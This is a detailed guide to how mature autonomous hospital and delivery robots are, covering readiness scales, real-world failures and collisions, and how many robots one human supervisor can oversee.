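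A hospital that has never bought a robot may want to know what robots can realistically do before it assesses a particular model. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI rated how well autonomous robots can do 14 tasks. It considered reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and practical constraints, and transfer, which is the ability to cope with new places and objects. For each task it looked at whichever robot did best, whether that was a humanoid, an arm, a wheeled machine or a drone.

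| Stage | Navigation | Industrial work | Household work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research: only fragments of the task shown | None | Assembling flat-pack furniture | Cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab: separate skills, under severe constraints | None | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
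| Validated in the lab: most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | None | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment: real use, but in a limited area or role | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food | None | None |
| Production deployment: commercial use with proven value, safety and quality | Underwater inspection | Picking and placing varied items | None |

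All three navigation tasks have reached real use, but only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks has. Epoch AI attributes this to navigation tolerating larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. The margin is smaller at a crowded lift, where a robot that is 10 centimetres off may hit someone's foot instead of getting in.

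The one industrial task in production got there partly because companies can design a warehouse around the robots. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and requests help with the rare items it can't manage.

The rating also depends on how broadly Epoch AI defined the task. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, and the firm's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months. Epoch AI still rates laundry folding as only "validated in the lab" because the task includes trousers, sheets and sweaters.

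The closest task to the hospital's is transporting a person inside a large building. Aethon's T3 robots find their way around hospitals with several floors, at less than 3 km/h, and WHILL's self-driving wheelchairs use lifts at Narita Airport in Japan, though they may follow fixed routes. No single robot had shown everything the task requires, including opening doors. Epoch AI had no direct measurements of reliability for this task and inferred from the robots' continued use that it was high. That inference is weak, because a hospital may keep using robots that its porters rescue several times a day. Wheeled food delivery robots, for example, occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

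Transfer is the criterion with the least evidence. Most demonstrations involve robots that developers have trained for a specific task in a specific setting, and Epoch AI advises readers not to assume transfer unless someone has shown it. In one of the few exceptions, the US company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items in a home new to it. But most deployments of robots that travel inside buildings are in fixed places that have already been mapped. This supports the hospital's decision to lower the grades for its second campus.

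These ratings describe the field in 2026, and robotics changes quickly, so a buyer should look for newer results on the relevant task. An impressive video alone would not be enough to change a rating. For transport inside buildings, stronger evidence would be one robot that opens doors, uses lifts and finds its destination in several unfamiliar buildings, with a published count of how often people helped it.

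Epoch AI's stages don't convert directly into TRLs. The stages describe the best robots at a task, and a particular supplier's machine may be far behind them.

### What the scale misses in systems that learn

At TRLs 8 and 9, NASA requires engineers to have thoroughly debugged all the software. That makes sense for a program written line by line, but if a car detector trained on images misses a white van against a bright sky, there may be no faulty line to correct. The developers usually have to add examples and train it again, which can change how it responds to other vehicles. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, NASA's guide no longer covers readiness levels for software because they were not standard in the software community, although the 2023 rules still define them.

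A learned system can also get worse without being changed. The detector might miss more cars as a hedge grows into the camera's view or a new type of delivery van becomes common. Its years of good service would still count towards TRL 9, even though conditions on the road have changed since then.

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, propose a version of the scale that deals with these problems. It runs from 0 to 9, and each level has its own review and its own requirements for data:

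- At levels 0 to 2, researchers develop the idea and test it on sample, simulated or public data.
- At levels 3 and 4, they turn it into a sound prototype and show that it works on real data from the intended use.
- At levels 5 and 6, it becomes part of a product, and engineers check how it copes when conditions differ from those in its training data.
- At levels 7 and 8, they integrate it with the rest of the system and test it under the expected conditions.
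- At level 9 it is in use, and the team monitors both its results and the data it receives.

The numbers are not interchangeable with NASA's. For example, Level 4 requires real data from the intended use, while a component can reach NASA's TRL 4 in a laboratory test that doesn't account for the intended surroundings. As on NASA's scale, the least mature part determines the level of the whole.

Several of the tests at levels 7 and 8 would suit the car detector. The hospital's supplier could keep a fixed set of recorded crossings, including the one where the robot missed a fast van, and run every new version of the detector on it. It could also flip the images so that cars approach from the other side, and check that the detector still finds them. And it could run a new version in "shadow mode", in which the software records its decisions while the supervisor still decides when the robot crosses.

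Shadow mode provides evidence without putting anyone at risk, but it takes time. At 120 crossings a day, a supplier would need 250 days without a miss to support a claim that the detector misses a car less than once in 10,000 crossings. A supplier that retrains the detector every month would have to restart the count each time, so it would never reach 250 days.

Lavin and colleagues require any change to a component in use to send it back to level 7 or earlier. They also recommend a short record for each technology that lists its data, assumptions and known weaknesses. In their example, for software that examines images of brain tissue, they warn that the whole model must be retrained if the source of the images changes. The equivalent for a hospital robot would be a warning against replacing a broken camera with a different type of camera.

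People who build such systems proposed the framework and illustrate it with their own projects. These projects show that the framework is workable, but not that it produces safer products than other methods. Its proposers acknowledge that it may be excessive for simple uses, but a detector that decides when a robot enters a road is not a simple use.

Another weakness of a single level is that it doesn't show how broad the claim is. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Commission, plots readiness against generality, meaning the range of tasks and situations a technology can handle. It covers a range of AI technologies, including self-driving cars and robots for logistics, home cleaning and inspection. Narrow versions can reach high TRLs, while more general ones are still far behind. A gentle slope in the curve is promising, and a steep drop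 shows where the difficulty lies.

The hospital could draw such a curve for its robots from the grades above. With a supervisor at the crossing, the robots are at TRL 7 on the first campus but TRL 4 if they must work on both. The lifts cause this steep drop, so a supplier that wants to sell to many hospitals should work on them first.

Other scales measure what TRLs leave out. The roadmap from SPARC, the European robotics partnership, grades a robot's abilities separately, including perception, motion, manipulation, dependability and decision-making. These levels describe what a robot can do, not how thoroughly anyone has proven it, so a laboratory prototype can score highly. GAO describes a ten-level scale for manufacturing readiness, which would matter to the hospital if the supplier had built its first six robots by hand and now had to produce sixty.

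The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published human readiness levels as a US standard in 2021. They run from 1 to 9 alongside the TRLs and grade how ready a system is for the people who will use it. The hospital's video link might be at TRL 8 even though no one has tested its control screen with a tired supervisor when two robots request help at once.

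## Why immature robots need people

A technology at a low readiness level still has failures that engineers haven't discovered or haven't fixed, so people have to deal with whatever goes wrong. The hospital's car detector is at TRL 4, and a supervisor watches the traffic at every crossing, while driving in the corridors is at TRL 9 and requires a supervisor only when a robot gets stuck. Immaturity is not the only reason robots need people, since the TALON is mature and still needs an operator to drive it.

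### Four jobs

The hospital's log of interventions already separates two jobs, preventing harm and restoring progress.

People also make judgements that a robot can't, such as whether there is room to squeeze past an occupied bed. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, describes how people support its fleet of over 2,000 delivery robots on US pavements. Remote supervisors help at road crossings and wherever a robot can't find a way through. Less often, someone nearby goes out to a robot that is damaged or has a flat battery.

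The fourth job is to give robots corrections to learn from. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) deals with fleets that learn from their human supervisors. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used both the failures and successes of 96 robots, which made 9,834 attempts at their tasks in one run. According to Estonia.ee, the delivery company Starship trains its software on about 200 million road crossings by its robots. A recording can serve as a correction only if it shows what the robot should have done, and often a person has to supply that.

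The jobs have different deadlines. A person has to prevent harm before it occurs, but can take as long over a judgement as the robot can safely wait, and can leave a correction for weeks as long as it is right. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, one experienced participant took over a robot that was exploring inefficiently and later thought that it might have recovered by itself. If a supplier used that takeover as a training example, the robot could learn to avoid something that would have worked.

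### What goes wrong

For the hospital robots, the main causes of trouble call for different responses:

| Cause | Example | What the person must do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread surroundings | Robot treats a glass door as open space | Stop it, or hold it back beforehand | Often under a second |
| Lost position | Robot uses the map of the wrong floor | Tell it where it is, or lead it to a known place | Minutes, if it has stopped somewhere harmless |
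| Untested situation | Fire hose lies across the path | Decide whether and how it should pass | Before it moves on |
| Blocked or stuck | Wheel caught at a lift door | Free the robot or clear the way | Minutes, or at once if it blocks an emergency route |
| Hardware fault | Motor fails | Remove or repair the robot | Seconds to warn traffic on the road, an hour in a quiet corridor |
| Lost communications | Robot enters an area without signal | Restore the link or walk to the robot | Before its safe waiting time runs out |
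| Unnoticed failure | Robot drives on after any of the above | Notice the failure, then act | Before harm follows |

GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) describes how a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a Chicago bus shelter on 22 March 2026 after three sensors that normally compensate for one another's failures all missed it. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that dirt and snow make glass easier to detect, so rain can make a familiar shelter harder for a robot to avoid. Extra sensors add little protection if they all fail to detect the same clean pane.

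Indoors, signs and posters can mislead a robot. In *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025), wrong and missed detections made up 60 per cent of the recorded causes of failure in real buildings. The robot often mistook posters for direction signs or room labels and wasted time reading them. The paper's percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they may come from only 15 recorded causes.

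A robot can also detect every obstacle correctly and still lose track of its own position. For *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) drove a robot through a Canadian forest over a year and evaluated nine positioning and mapping methods on 64 kilometres of data. Laser-based methods could locate the robot on a map made in another season. Methods based on cameras or radar were prone to failure, sometimes even within one season. Tall snowbanks and stretches that looked alike were particularly difficult. A hospital robot may face both problems, because snow cleared from paths forms banks beside them and corridors may look the same on every floor.

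A robot that does well in simulation may still have this problem. *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026) tested a robot that stacks boxes. The real robot misjudged which way it was facing, which never happened in simulation, because the simulator supplied its true position.

Public places also produce situations that nobody thought to test. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, spent a week following delivery robots in each of two districts of Seoul. Pedestrians fiddled with the robots' antennas, and some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. If a visitor opened a hospital robot carrying medicines, someone would have to decide whether the delivery could continue. In the busier district, people walked fast and looked straight ahead, so they often noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment. An employee watched the robots there from a distance.

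A stuck robot may need only brief help. In *WildOS*, the safety operator moved the robot about five metres along the route it had failed to choose, then let it drive on. But one mistake can strand several robots at once. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the delivery company Coco says an error made several robots change route simultaneously as they left their station, blocking the pavement.

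Hardware faults take longer to fix if nobody is on site, because a remote supervisor can restart a computer but can't replace a motor. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 30 faults on 22 of its 96 robots. Nineteen began with computing or the network and lasted a median of 15 minutes. Nine were hardware faults, and they occurred on just six robots. It makes sense to withdraw a robot after a second similar fault instead of assigning someone to watch it.

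When communications fail, the robot also loses its supervisor, so the hospital has to decide in advance what the robot does without a signal. It can pull over in a corridor, but on the road it should finish crossing if the way is clear. The supervisor's computer can also raise an alert when a robot's messages stop. In the underground run described in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, the robots sent a short message about once a second. If the hospital's robots did the same, five seconds without a message could trigger the alert.

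### Trouble the robot detects, and trouble it doesn't

A robot that detects trouble and stops safely can wait for help. If a robot can fail without detecting the failure, someone has to watch it continuously wherever such a failure could hurt somebody.

*Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) describes the company's procedures for minor and serious events, which both start with the robot detecting a problem. When the robot detects that it can't continue safely, it flags the problem and a remote supervisor guides it. When it detects an impact, it immediately alerts a supervisor, who can call in an incident team.

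In September 2023, a Starship robot at Arizona State University changed direction abruptly and knocked over a staff member. According to the police report obtained by 404 Media, the robot began to drive away, then reversed towards the woman while she was still on the ground. Someone watching live might not have prevented the fall, but could have stopped the robot from coming back. Software can also prevent such a return without live supervision, by keeping the robot still after any contact until a person has checked the scene.

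Studies of robots that request help can easily miss failures of this kind. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) tested a system that brings in a person when a robot's action fails. The paper lists as a limitation that it did not examine in detail what happens when the robot fails to detect a failure and so never requests help. The hospital can look for undetected failures with the staged faults it uses to test for level 3.

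When a robot stops in a dangerous place, people must be able to intervene as well as detect the problem. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) records that a hardware fault stranded a Coco robot on a railway line, where a train destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. An alarm would have helped only if somebody could have removed the robot or stopped the train in time.

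The hospital should therefore sort failures by where they happen. If a robot loses its position in a wide corridor, it can pull over and wait ten minutes. If it loses its position in a lift doorway, someone has to help within a minute or two, because patients may need the lift. When the robot fails to detect a fast car on the road, it sends no alert, so the supervisor has to watch the whole crossing.

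### Why a distant supervisor is too slow to prevent some collisions

Suppose a patient steps out one metre in front of a hospital robot travelling at 0.9 metres per second. The robot covers that metre in 1.1 seconds. In that time, the video has to reach the supervisor, the supervisor has to react, and the stop command has to travel back. The distance the robot needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × total delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

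Streeter reports that people typically respond to a signal in less than a second when they are focused and in up to two seconds when distracted. Serve's robots brake at about 0.5g, or 4.9 metres per second squared. If the video and the command together take 0.4 seconds, and the robot's own system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the stopping distances are as follows:

| Who triggers the stop | Total delay | At 0.9 m/s | At 5 m/s |
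|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own system | 0.1 s | 0.2 m | 3.1 m |
| Focused remote supervisor | 1.4 s | 1.3 m | 9.6 m |
| Distracted remote supervisor | 2.4 s | 2.2 m | 14.6 m |

Serve lists a top speed of 5 metres per second (18 km/h) for its latest robots. Even at the much lower speed used in the hospital, a focused supervisor would stop the robot 30 centimetres too late. Protective stops must therefore be onboard and work without a radio link.

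An accident with a driverless Waymo car shows the same division of work. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when a student came out from between stopped vehicles. The car braked on its own but still hit her. After the collision, a remote assistant in Michigan contacted the emergency services, which could not have prevented the impact but could matter a great deal to an injured person.

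At the hospital's crossing, the supervisor has more time because the most important decision comes before the robot moves. While the robot waits at the kerb, a delay of a second or two does no harm. Once it is on the road, the supervisor can respond to a car far away, but not to one that suddenly pulls out beside the robot.

### Fourteen minutes underground

Supervision can also help robots achieve more when nobody is in danger. In September 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Subterranean Challenge, in which robots searched tunnels, an underground urban area and a cave for 40 objects such as backpacks and phones. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that only one person per team could communicate with the robots during a run, because the organisers wanted to limit human intervention and push the teams towards greater autonomy.

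Team MARBLE came third with two walking robots and two wheeled ones. Its supervisor intervened five times in the 60-minute run, but only two of the interventions made much difference. In those two, the supervisor steered robots for a total of 14 minutes. The first began three minutes into the run, when the supervisor spent 240 seconds steering a walking robot through a narrow passage in the cave. Later, the supervisor spent 598 seconds steering the other walking robot through fog, where it could not plan a path.

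Biggie and Heckman, in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, report that these two interventions led to a "significant increase in exploration area". The interventions also led to eight of the 18 objects that earned the team points. The text of *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* attributes two of these objects to the cave passage and six to the fog, but a table in the paper reverses these figures. The team could not repeat the run without a supervisor, so nobody knows what the robots would have found elsewhere in those 14 minutes.

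Both interventions depended on judgement. According to Biggie and Heckman, the robot's software avoided the narrow passage because the robot was more likely to get stuck there, but the supervisor judged the risk worth taking. In the fog, the supervisor expected a large unexplored area on the other side. A competition team that misjudges such a risk may lose a robot and some points, whereas a hospital supervisor who makes a robot squeeze past a bed is putting a patient at risk.

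The other three interventions achieved less. Two, of 21 and 24 seconds, were precautions to keep robots from leaving the course. In the third, the supervisor tried for 200 seconds to steer a robot down some stairs, but the radio link kept failing. The supervisor was too busy during the run to report three objects that the robots had sent back information about.

The team also lost robots because the technology was immature. A computer fault, probably caused by vibration, stopped one after 37 minutes. Three minutes later another slipped on a wet-looking rock face in the cave, fell over and lost track of its position. The supervisor could do nothing for either robot. The team suggests better protection from vibration and software that lets a fallen robot get up and find its position again.

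In an earlier round of the challenge, a different team's supervisor had to make up for a software bug. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a walking robot that kept receiving an automatic command to return home when it should have been exploring. The supervisor intervened more and more often, and after 54 minutes gave up on autonomous exploration. The robot continued its mission with the supervisor setting every waypoint in place of the software.

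Team MARBLE's supervisor could spend ten minutes on one robot only because the other three needed no attention. The result supports occasional human judgement for robots that can already operate unattended. It doesn't show that one person could supervise four robots near a road, because there were no pedestrians underground and a robot that stopped there endangered nobody.

### Collisions in West Hollywood and Tallinn

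On 12 September 2025, a Serve delivery robot in West Hollywood repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter along the pavement. As Chaney accelerated to get round it, the robot braked suddenly and the scooter ran into it. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve says that a system meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way to them had instead made the robot obstruct him. The robot then detected a person close by and came to a full stop, which Serve considers its "fail-safe state". In KABC's *Delivery robot hits man on mobility scooter in West Hollywood* (2025), Chaney says the robot then backed into him.

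Serve said nobody was steering the robot remotely, as Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. A supervisor watching the live video could probably have recognised the repeated blocking and parked the robot at the edge of the pavement, but one waiting for an alert might have received none until the collision, because the robot's software was trying to give way. The final stop happened too quickly for either to prevent the impact.

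An onboard rule would be more dependable. If a hospital robot has changed direction twice in front of the same person, it could move aside, stay there and alert the supervisor. The hospital should test the rule with wheelchair and mobility scooter users, who can't step round a robot that stops in front of them.

On 26 October 2026 a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and the bus hit the robot. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that standing passengers fell when the driver braked. A sensor on the robot's bumper could not have protected them, since the braking caused their injuries.

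A Starship delivery robot misread a crossing signal and did not detect its mistake. Starship blamed the evening light, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. A supervisor who had to approve the crossing would have had time to compare the signal with the moving traffic, if the video was clear enough, and could have held the robot at the kerb.

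Starship's fleet makes 100,000 crossings a day, according to Estonia.ee. If supervisors had to approve every crossing, and each took 90 seconds of their time, as at the hospital, the company would need 2,500 hours of supervision a day. It could require approval only at junctions with confusing signals, but it would first have to identify those junctions.

Accounts of what happened after the collision differ. In the Chinese news report *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (凤凰网, 2026), a Starship executive says the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes, then contacted the support team and left the road. According to The Machine Record, the company said the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. The city's transport company complained that the robot left before the police arrived. A supervisor who received an immediate alert could have checked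 for injuries, called for help and kept the robot nearby.

### When more supervision is the wrong remedy

Low readiness justifies more supervision only if a person can detect a failure and correct it in time. *CheckVLA* (2026) analysed 140 failures that remained after a program had monitored robots' actions and tried to repair them. In 31.4 per cent of these failures, the alarm came too late or not at all. In another 23.6 per cent, the situation was already physically beyond recovery. In 14.3 per cent, the robot's software had made an error that a correct alarm could not repair. The repair itself caused trouble in 7.1 per cent, and in 5.0 per cent the program interrupted a robot that would otherwise have succeeded. Human supervisors can fail in the same ways, though the percentages would differ.

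Remote supervisors can cause failures as well as prevent them, and a supervisor who relies on the robot's cameras may miss what the robot misses. Two days after the Serve robot broke the bus shelter in Chicago, a Coco robot hit another shelter. According to GRASP Lab, Coco told reporters that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter. In Tallinn, a remotely driven taxi crashed after its operator stopped at a red light, then drove through the junction. The taxi company blamed human error, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*.

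The hospital's crossing meets the condition only if the supervisor can see far enough. A robot moving at 0.9 metres per second takes 7.8 seconds to cross a 7-metre-wide road. A car at 50 km/h travels 108 metres in that time, so the supervisor must be able to see at least that far in each direction to avoid relying on drivers to brake. If a bend hides everything beyond 60 metres, a more attentive supervisor won't solve the problem, but slowing traffic to 20 km/h would, because it reduces the required distance to 43 metres.

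On the second campus, the same reasoning leads to a different remedy for each immature function:

| Function | Can a person detect the failure in time? | Can a person correct it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using older lifts, TRL 4 | Yes, if someone is beside the lift | Yes, by holding the door and moving the robot | Close supervision on site |
| Driving on the steep ramp, TRL 5 | Perhaps, when the robot starts to slide | No, if its brakes are already on | Keep people off the ramp during tests |
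| Crossing with a supervisor, TRL 5 | Not if the video freezes | Not without a working link | A person at the kerb, or no crossing |

Remote supervision at this crossing itself depends on an immature technology. A second supervisor watching the same frozen picture would not help, but a person at the kerb could see the road directly and use a stop button with its own short-range link.

Companies already use remedies other than supervision. After the accident in Chicago, Serve made its robots slow down near bus shelters. Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter and gives people twice as long to get out of the way. Starship sent its robots around the junction in Tallinn while it investigated. City of Tampere's *Driverless robot bus* (2026) describes buses in Finland that combine other safety measures with supervision. They follow a fixed route at low speed and stop automatically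 when they detect an obstacle, while professionals monitor them remotely and can intervene.

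## Deciding how many people must watch, and how closely

Where a person can detect a failure and correct it in time, the hospital still has to decide how closely someone must watch, and how many robots that person can look after. People who run unmanned boats face the same decision. ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, from a 2015 workshop of the Alliance for Coastal Technologies, distinguishes three grades of supervision:

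- In attended operation, someone watches the vessel continuously, ready to act at once.
- In monitored operation, someone checks the vessel at regular intervals and does other work in between, relying partly on its alarms.
- In independent operation, someone reviews the vessel's status from time to time and relies largely on its alarms.

Attended operation needs a constant data link, so a supervisor whose link has dropped is no longer attending, even if they are still looking at the screen. Monitored operation needs a vessel that can follow a plan by itself, a link good enough for remote steering, and sometimes a person close enough to reach the vessel. In independent operation, the vessel may be too far away to steer or reach, so it must carry a complete plan that includes what to do in different circumstances.

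Remote steering is always attended operation, but people may also attend a vessel that steers itself. According to ACT, operators choose the grade that keeps the risk tolerable, given the vessel's autonomy and surroundings. Each organisation has to define its own limit for tolerable risk.

### Assigning a grade

The table below combines the three grades with the levels of autonomy and readiness and the deadlines for human help. It is not a published standard, and its boundaries are matters of judgement. The hospital applies the table separately to each part of the route and uses the strictest grade that any row gives.

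| | Attended | Monitored | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person steers, approves moves or watches for hazards | The robot drives itself and stops safely, but may fail without sending an alert | The robot solves common problems and reliably sends an alert about the rest |
| Readiness of the technology in use there | TRL 6 or lower | TRL 7 or 8 | TRL 9 |
| Worst harm that a person could still prevent | Serious injury | Minor injury or a blocked route | Late delivery |
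| Time available to respond | Seconds | Minutes | Hours |

The corridors are rated as monitored. Driving there is at TRL 9, but the robots have not yet been shown to send an alert about every failure, and a stopped robot can block the way. The lifts are also rated as monitored, but someone has to be nearby because a robot stuck in the doorway needs a response within one or two minutes. The crossing is at TRL 8 with a supervisor, but the other three rows make it attended. A robot that takes linen through a locked service corridor at night could qualify for independent operation once its alerts have passed the staged-fault test.

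The harm row covers only harm that someone watching the robot could still prevent. If a frail patient steps out a metre ahead of a robot, the collision could be serious, but only the robot's own brakes can prevent it. Watching the robot more closely would therefore not make the corridor safer.

These grades are a minimum, since the law may require closer supervision than the table does.

### From attention to a number of robots

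Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. After a person attends to a robot, its performance declines until it falls below an acceptable threshold, for instance because the robot has reached an obstacle it can't get round. The time this takes is the neglect time. The interaction time is how long a person then needs to get the robot working again. Together they give the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

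attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If a robot takes up a tenth of a person's time, that person can run ten of them. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 at the end is the robot that the person is helping while the others run by themselves.

The hospital's trial gives a neglect time of 240 minutes and an interaction time of 3 minutes, so fan-out is 240 / 3 + 1 = 81.

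No supervisor could look after 81 of these robots. The formula would hold only if each robot needed help exactly when the supervisor had finished with the one before, all day, with no breaks. The 240 minutes also exclude planned help. On a typical 20-minute trip, the supervisor spends 2 minutes on the lifts and the crossing, which leaves 18 minutes of neglect time and gives a fan-out of 18 / 2 + 1 = 10.

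### Calls that coincide

Even without the planned help, 81 would be far too many. Suppose the hospital had 20 robots, each needing an intervention every 4 hours. The supervisor would get five calls an hour, and at 3 minutes each they would take 15 minutes, a quarter of the time. If the calls come at random, roughly a quarter of them arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot and have to wait.

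A standard queueing formula shows how the waits grow with the fleet. It assumes that most calls are short and a few are long:

| Robots | Calls an hour | Supervisor busy | Calls that wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 1 in 4 | 1 minute |
| 40 | 10 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 3 minutes |
| 60 | 15 | 75% | 3 in 4 | 9 minutes |

The table slightly overstates the waits, because a robot that has already stopped makes no new calls. But its figures are averages, and with 20 robots about 15 per cent of calls wait more than two minutes, which is too long for a robot in a lift doorway.

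*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn to handle objects, makes a similar estimate. From measurements of a single robot, it calculates that ten robots would occupy one person for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages set no upper bound on the number of simultaneous alerts or on waiting times.

The acceptable wait depends on where the robots are waiting. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that one remote driver for every two trucks was enough to keep the average wait below 20 minutes. A freight company may be able to build such a delay into its timetable. A hospital could do the same for linen deliveries, as long as the robot waits where it causes no harm.

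Robots' calls for help in a real hospital may coincide more often than random calls would. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, replayed 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital in a simulation with two delivery robots. People had to load the robots and receive the deliveries. One dispatching program was designed to reduce lateness and account for the staff time each robot would need. Even so, 46 per cent of its robot trips began when no porter was free, compared with 18 per cent when trips were chosen at random. The program mainly chose a robot when it predicted that doing so would reduce lateness, which tends to be when porters are busy.

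When Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation allowed a robot to leave only if staff were free to load and receive it, calls to staff halved and lateness fell, mostly because fewer robots went out. The simulation relies on assumed handling times, and the original program made only two or three robot trips a day, so the percentages may not apply to a busier fleet. The rule is still easy to copy, since the hospital's dispatching software could hold a robot at its station while the supervisor is busy and two other robots are already waiting at the kerb.

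A single fault can also stop many robots at once. If the wireless network failed and each of 20 robots needed a three-minute restart by the same supervisor, the last would wait 57 minutes for its turn. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applies a model of such batches of calls to driverless taxis. It sets the number of remote operators in proportion to the size of a batch, so that calls outnumber operators only 0.1 per cent of the time. The hospital can't afford 20 supervisors for a rare network fault, so it should make sure all its robots can wait safely for an hour.

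### Understanding the problem, and noticing it at all

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides interaction time into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, understanding its situation, working out what it should do, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Goodrich think the need to understand each new situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

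Olsen and Wood measured fan-out directly by giving each participant 18 simulated robots and counting how many were moving on average. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze. The average was only 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 for robots that planned a way round them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots was 9.1. A smaller screen, which made people scroll, increased the effort per robot by 25 to 46 per cent. The simulated robots never crashed, so people could trust them more than real ones.

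Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by putting a robot in a random place and timing it until it got stuck, but the results were consistently too high. In practice, people redirected robots before they got stuck and gave them short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. A supplier's figure from unattended tests is likely to be too high for the same reason. The hospital's figure of 240 minutes comes from a trial with real supervisors, but it is based only on the help the robots needed, so the hospital should also record how often supervisors check on a robot that turns out to be fine.

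A robot can also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft in two 30-minute sessions. Once they had selected an aircraft with a problem, they took 82 seconds on average to deal with it. Aircraft that had to queue waited 35 seconds. When the person had not noticed the problem, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the total delay in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

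Including these delays cut the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36 to 67 per cent. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, in which the computer acted unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed them. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak, but unnoticed problems caused delays in every version.

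If a stopped hospital robot waits an average of 10 minutes before anyone notices and another minute in the queue, fan-out falls from 81 to about 18 (240 / (3 + 1 + 10) + 1). Reliable alerts would recover most of the difference, but a faster way to steer the robots would recover very little.

Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, describe how each additional vehicle assigned to one person adds less to the total work done than the one before, until adding another reduces it.

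### Why level 2 allows only one or two robots

On the scale for field robots, a level 2 robot goes an hour between interventions, but one person may look after only one or two of them. If a rescue takes 8 minutes, including the walk, the basic formula gives a much higher fan-out of 60 / 8 + 1, or about 8 robots per person.

The formula leaves out the time spent checking on robots. At level 2 the robot may fail without sending an alert, so the person has to go and look. Suppose they check each robot every 10 minutes and each check takes 2 minutes. Checking then takes 12 minutes an hour per robot, and the rescue brings the total to 20, a third of the person's time. Two robots would take two-thirds of it, and three would take all of it.

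Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, two robots is the limit here.

At level 3 the robots call for help, so the person no longer has to do most of the checking. One 8-minute rescue every 8 hours averages only a minute an hour per robot. If the robots needed help just as rarely but couldn't call for it, the person would still spend 12 minutes an hour checking each one and could look after no more than three or four.

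### What happens to the person who watches

These calculations treat the supervisor as equally alert and skilled all day. Bainbridge (1983) explains in *Ironies of Automation* how automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. One irony, as summarised in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. The automation handles the ordinary cases and leaves the operator with the unusual ones.

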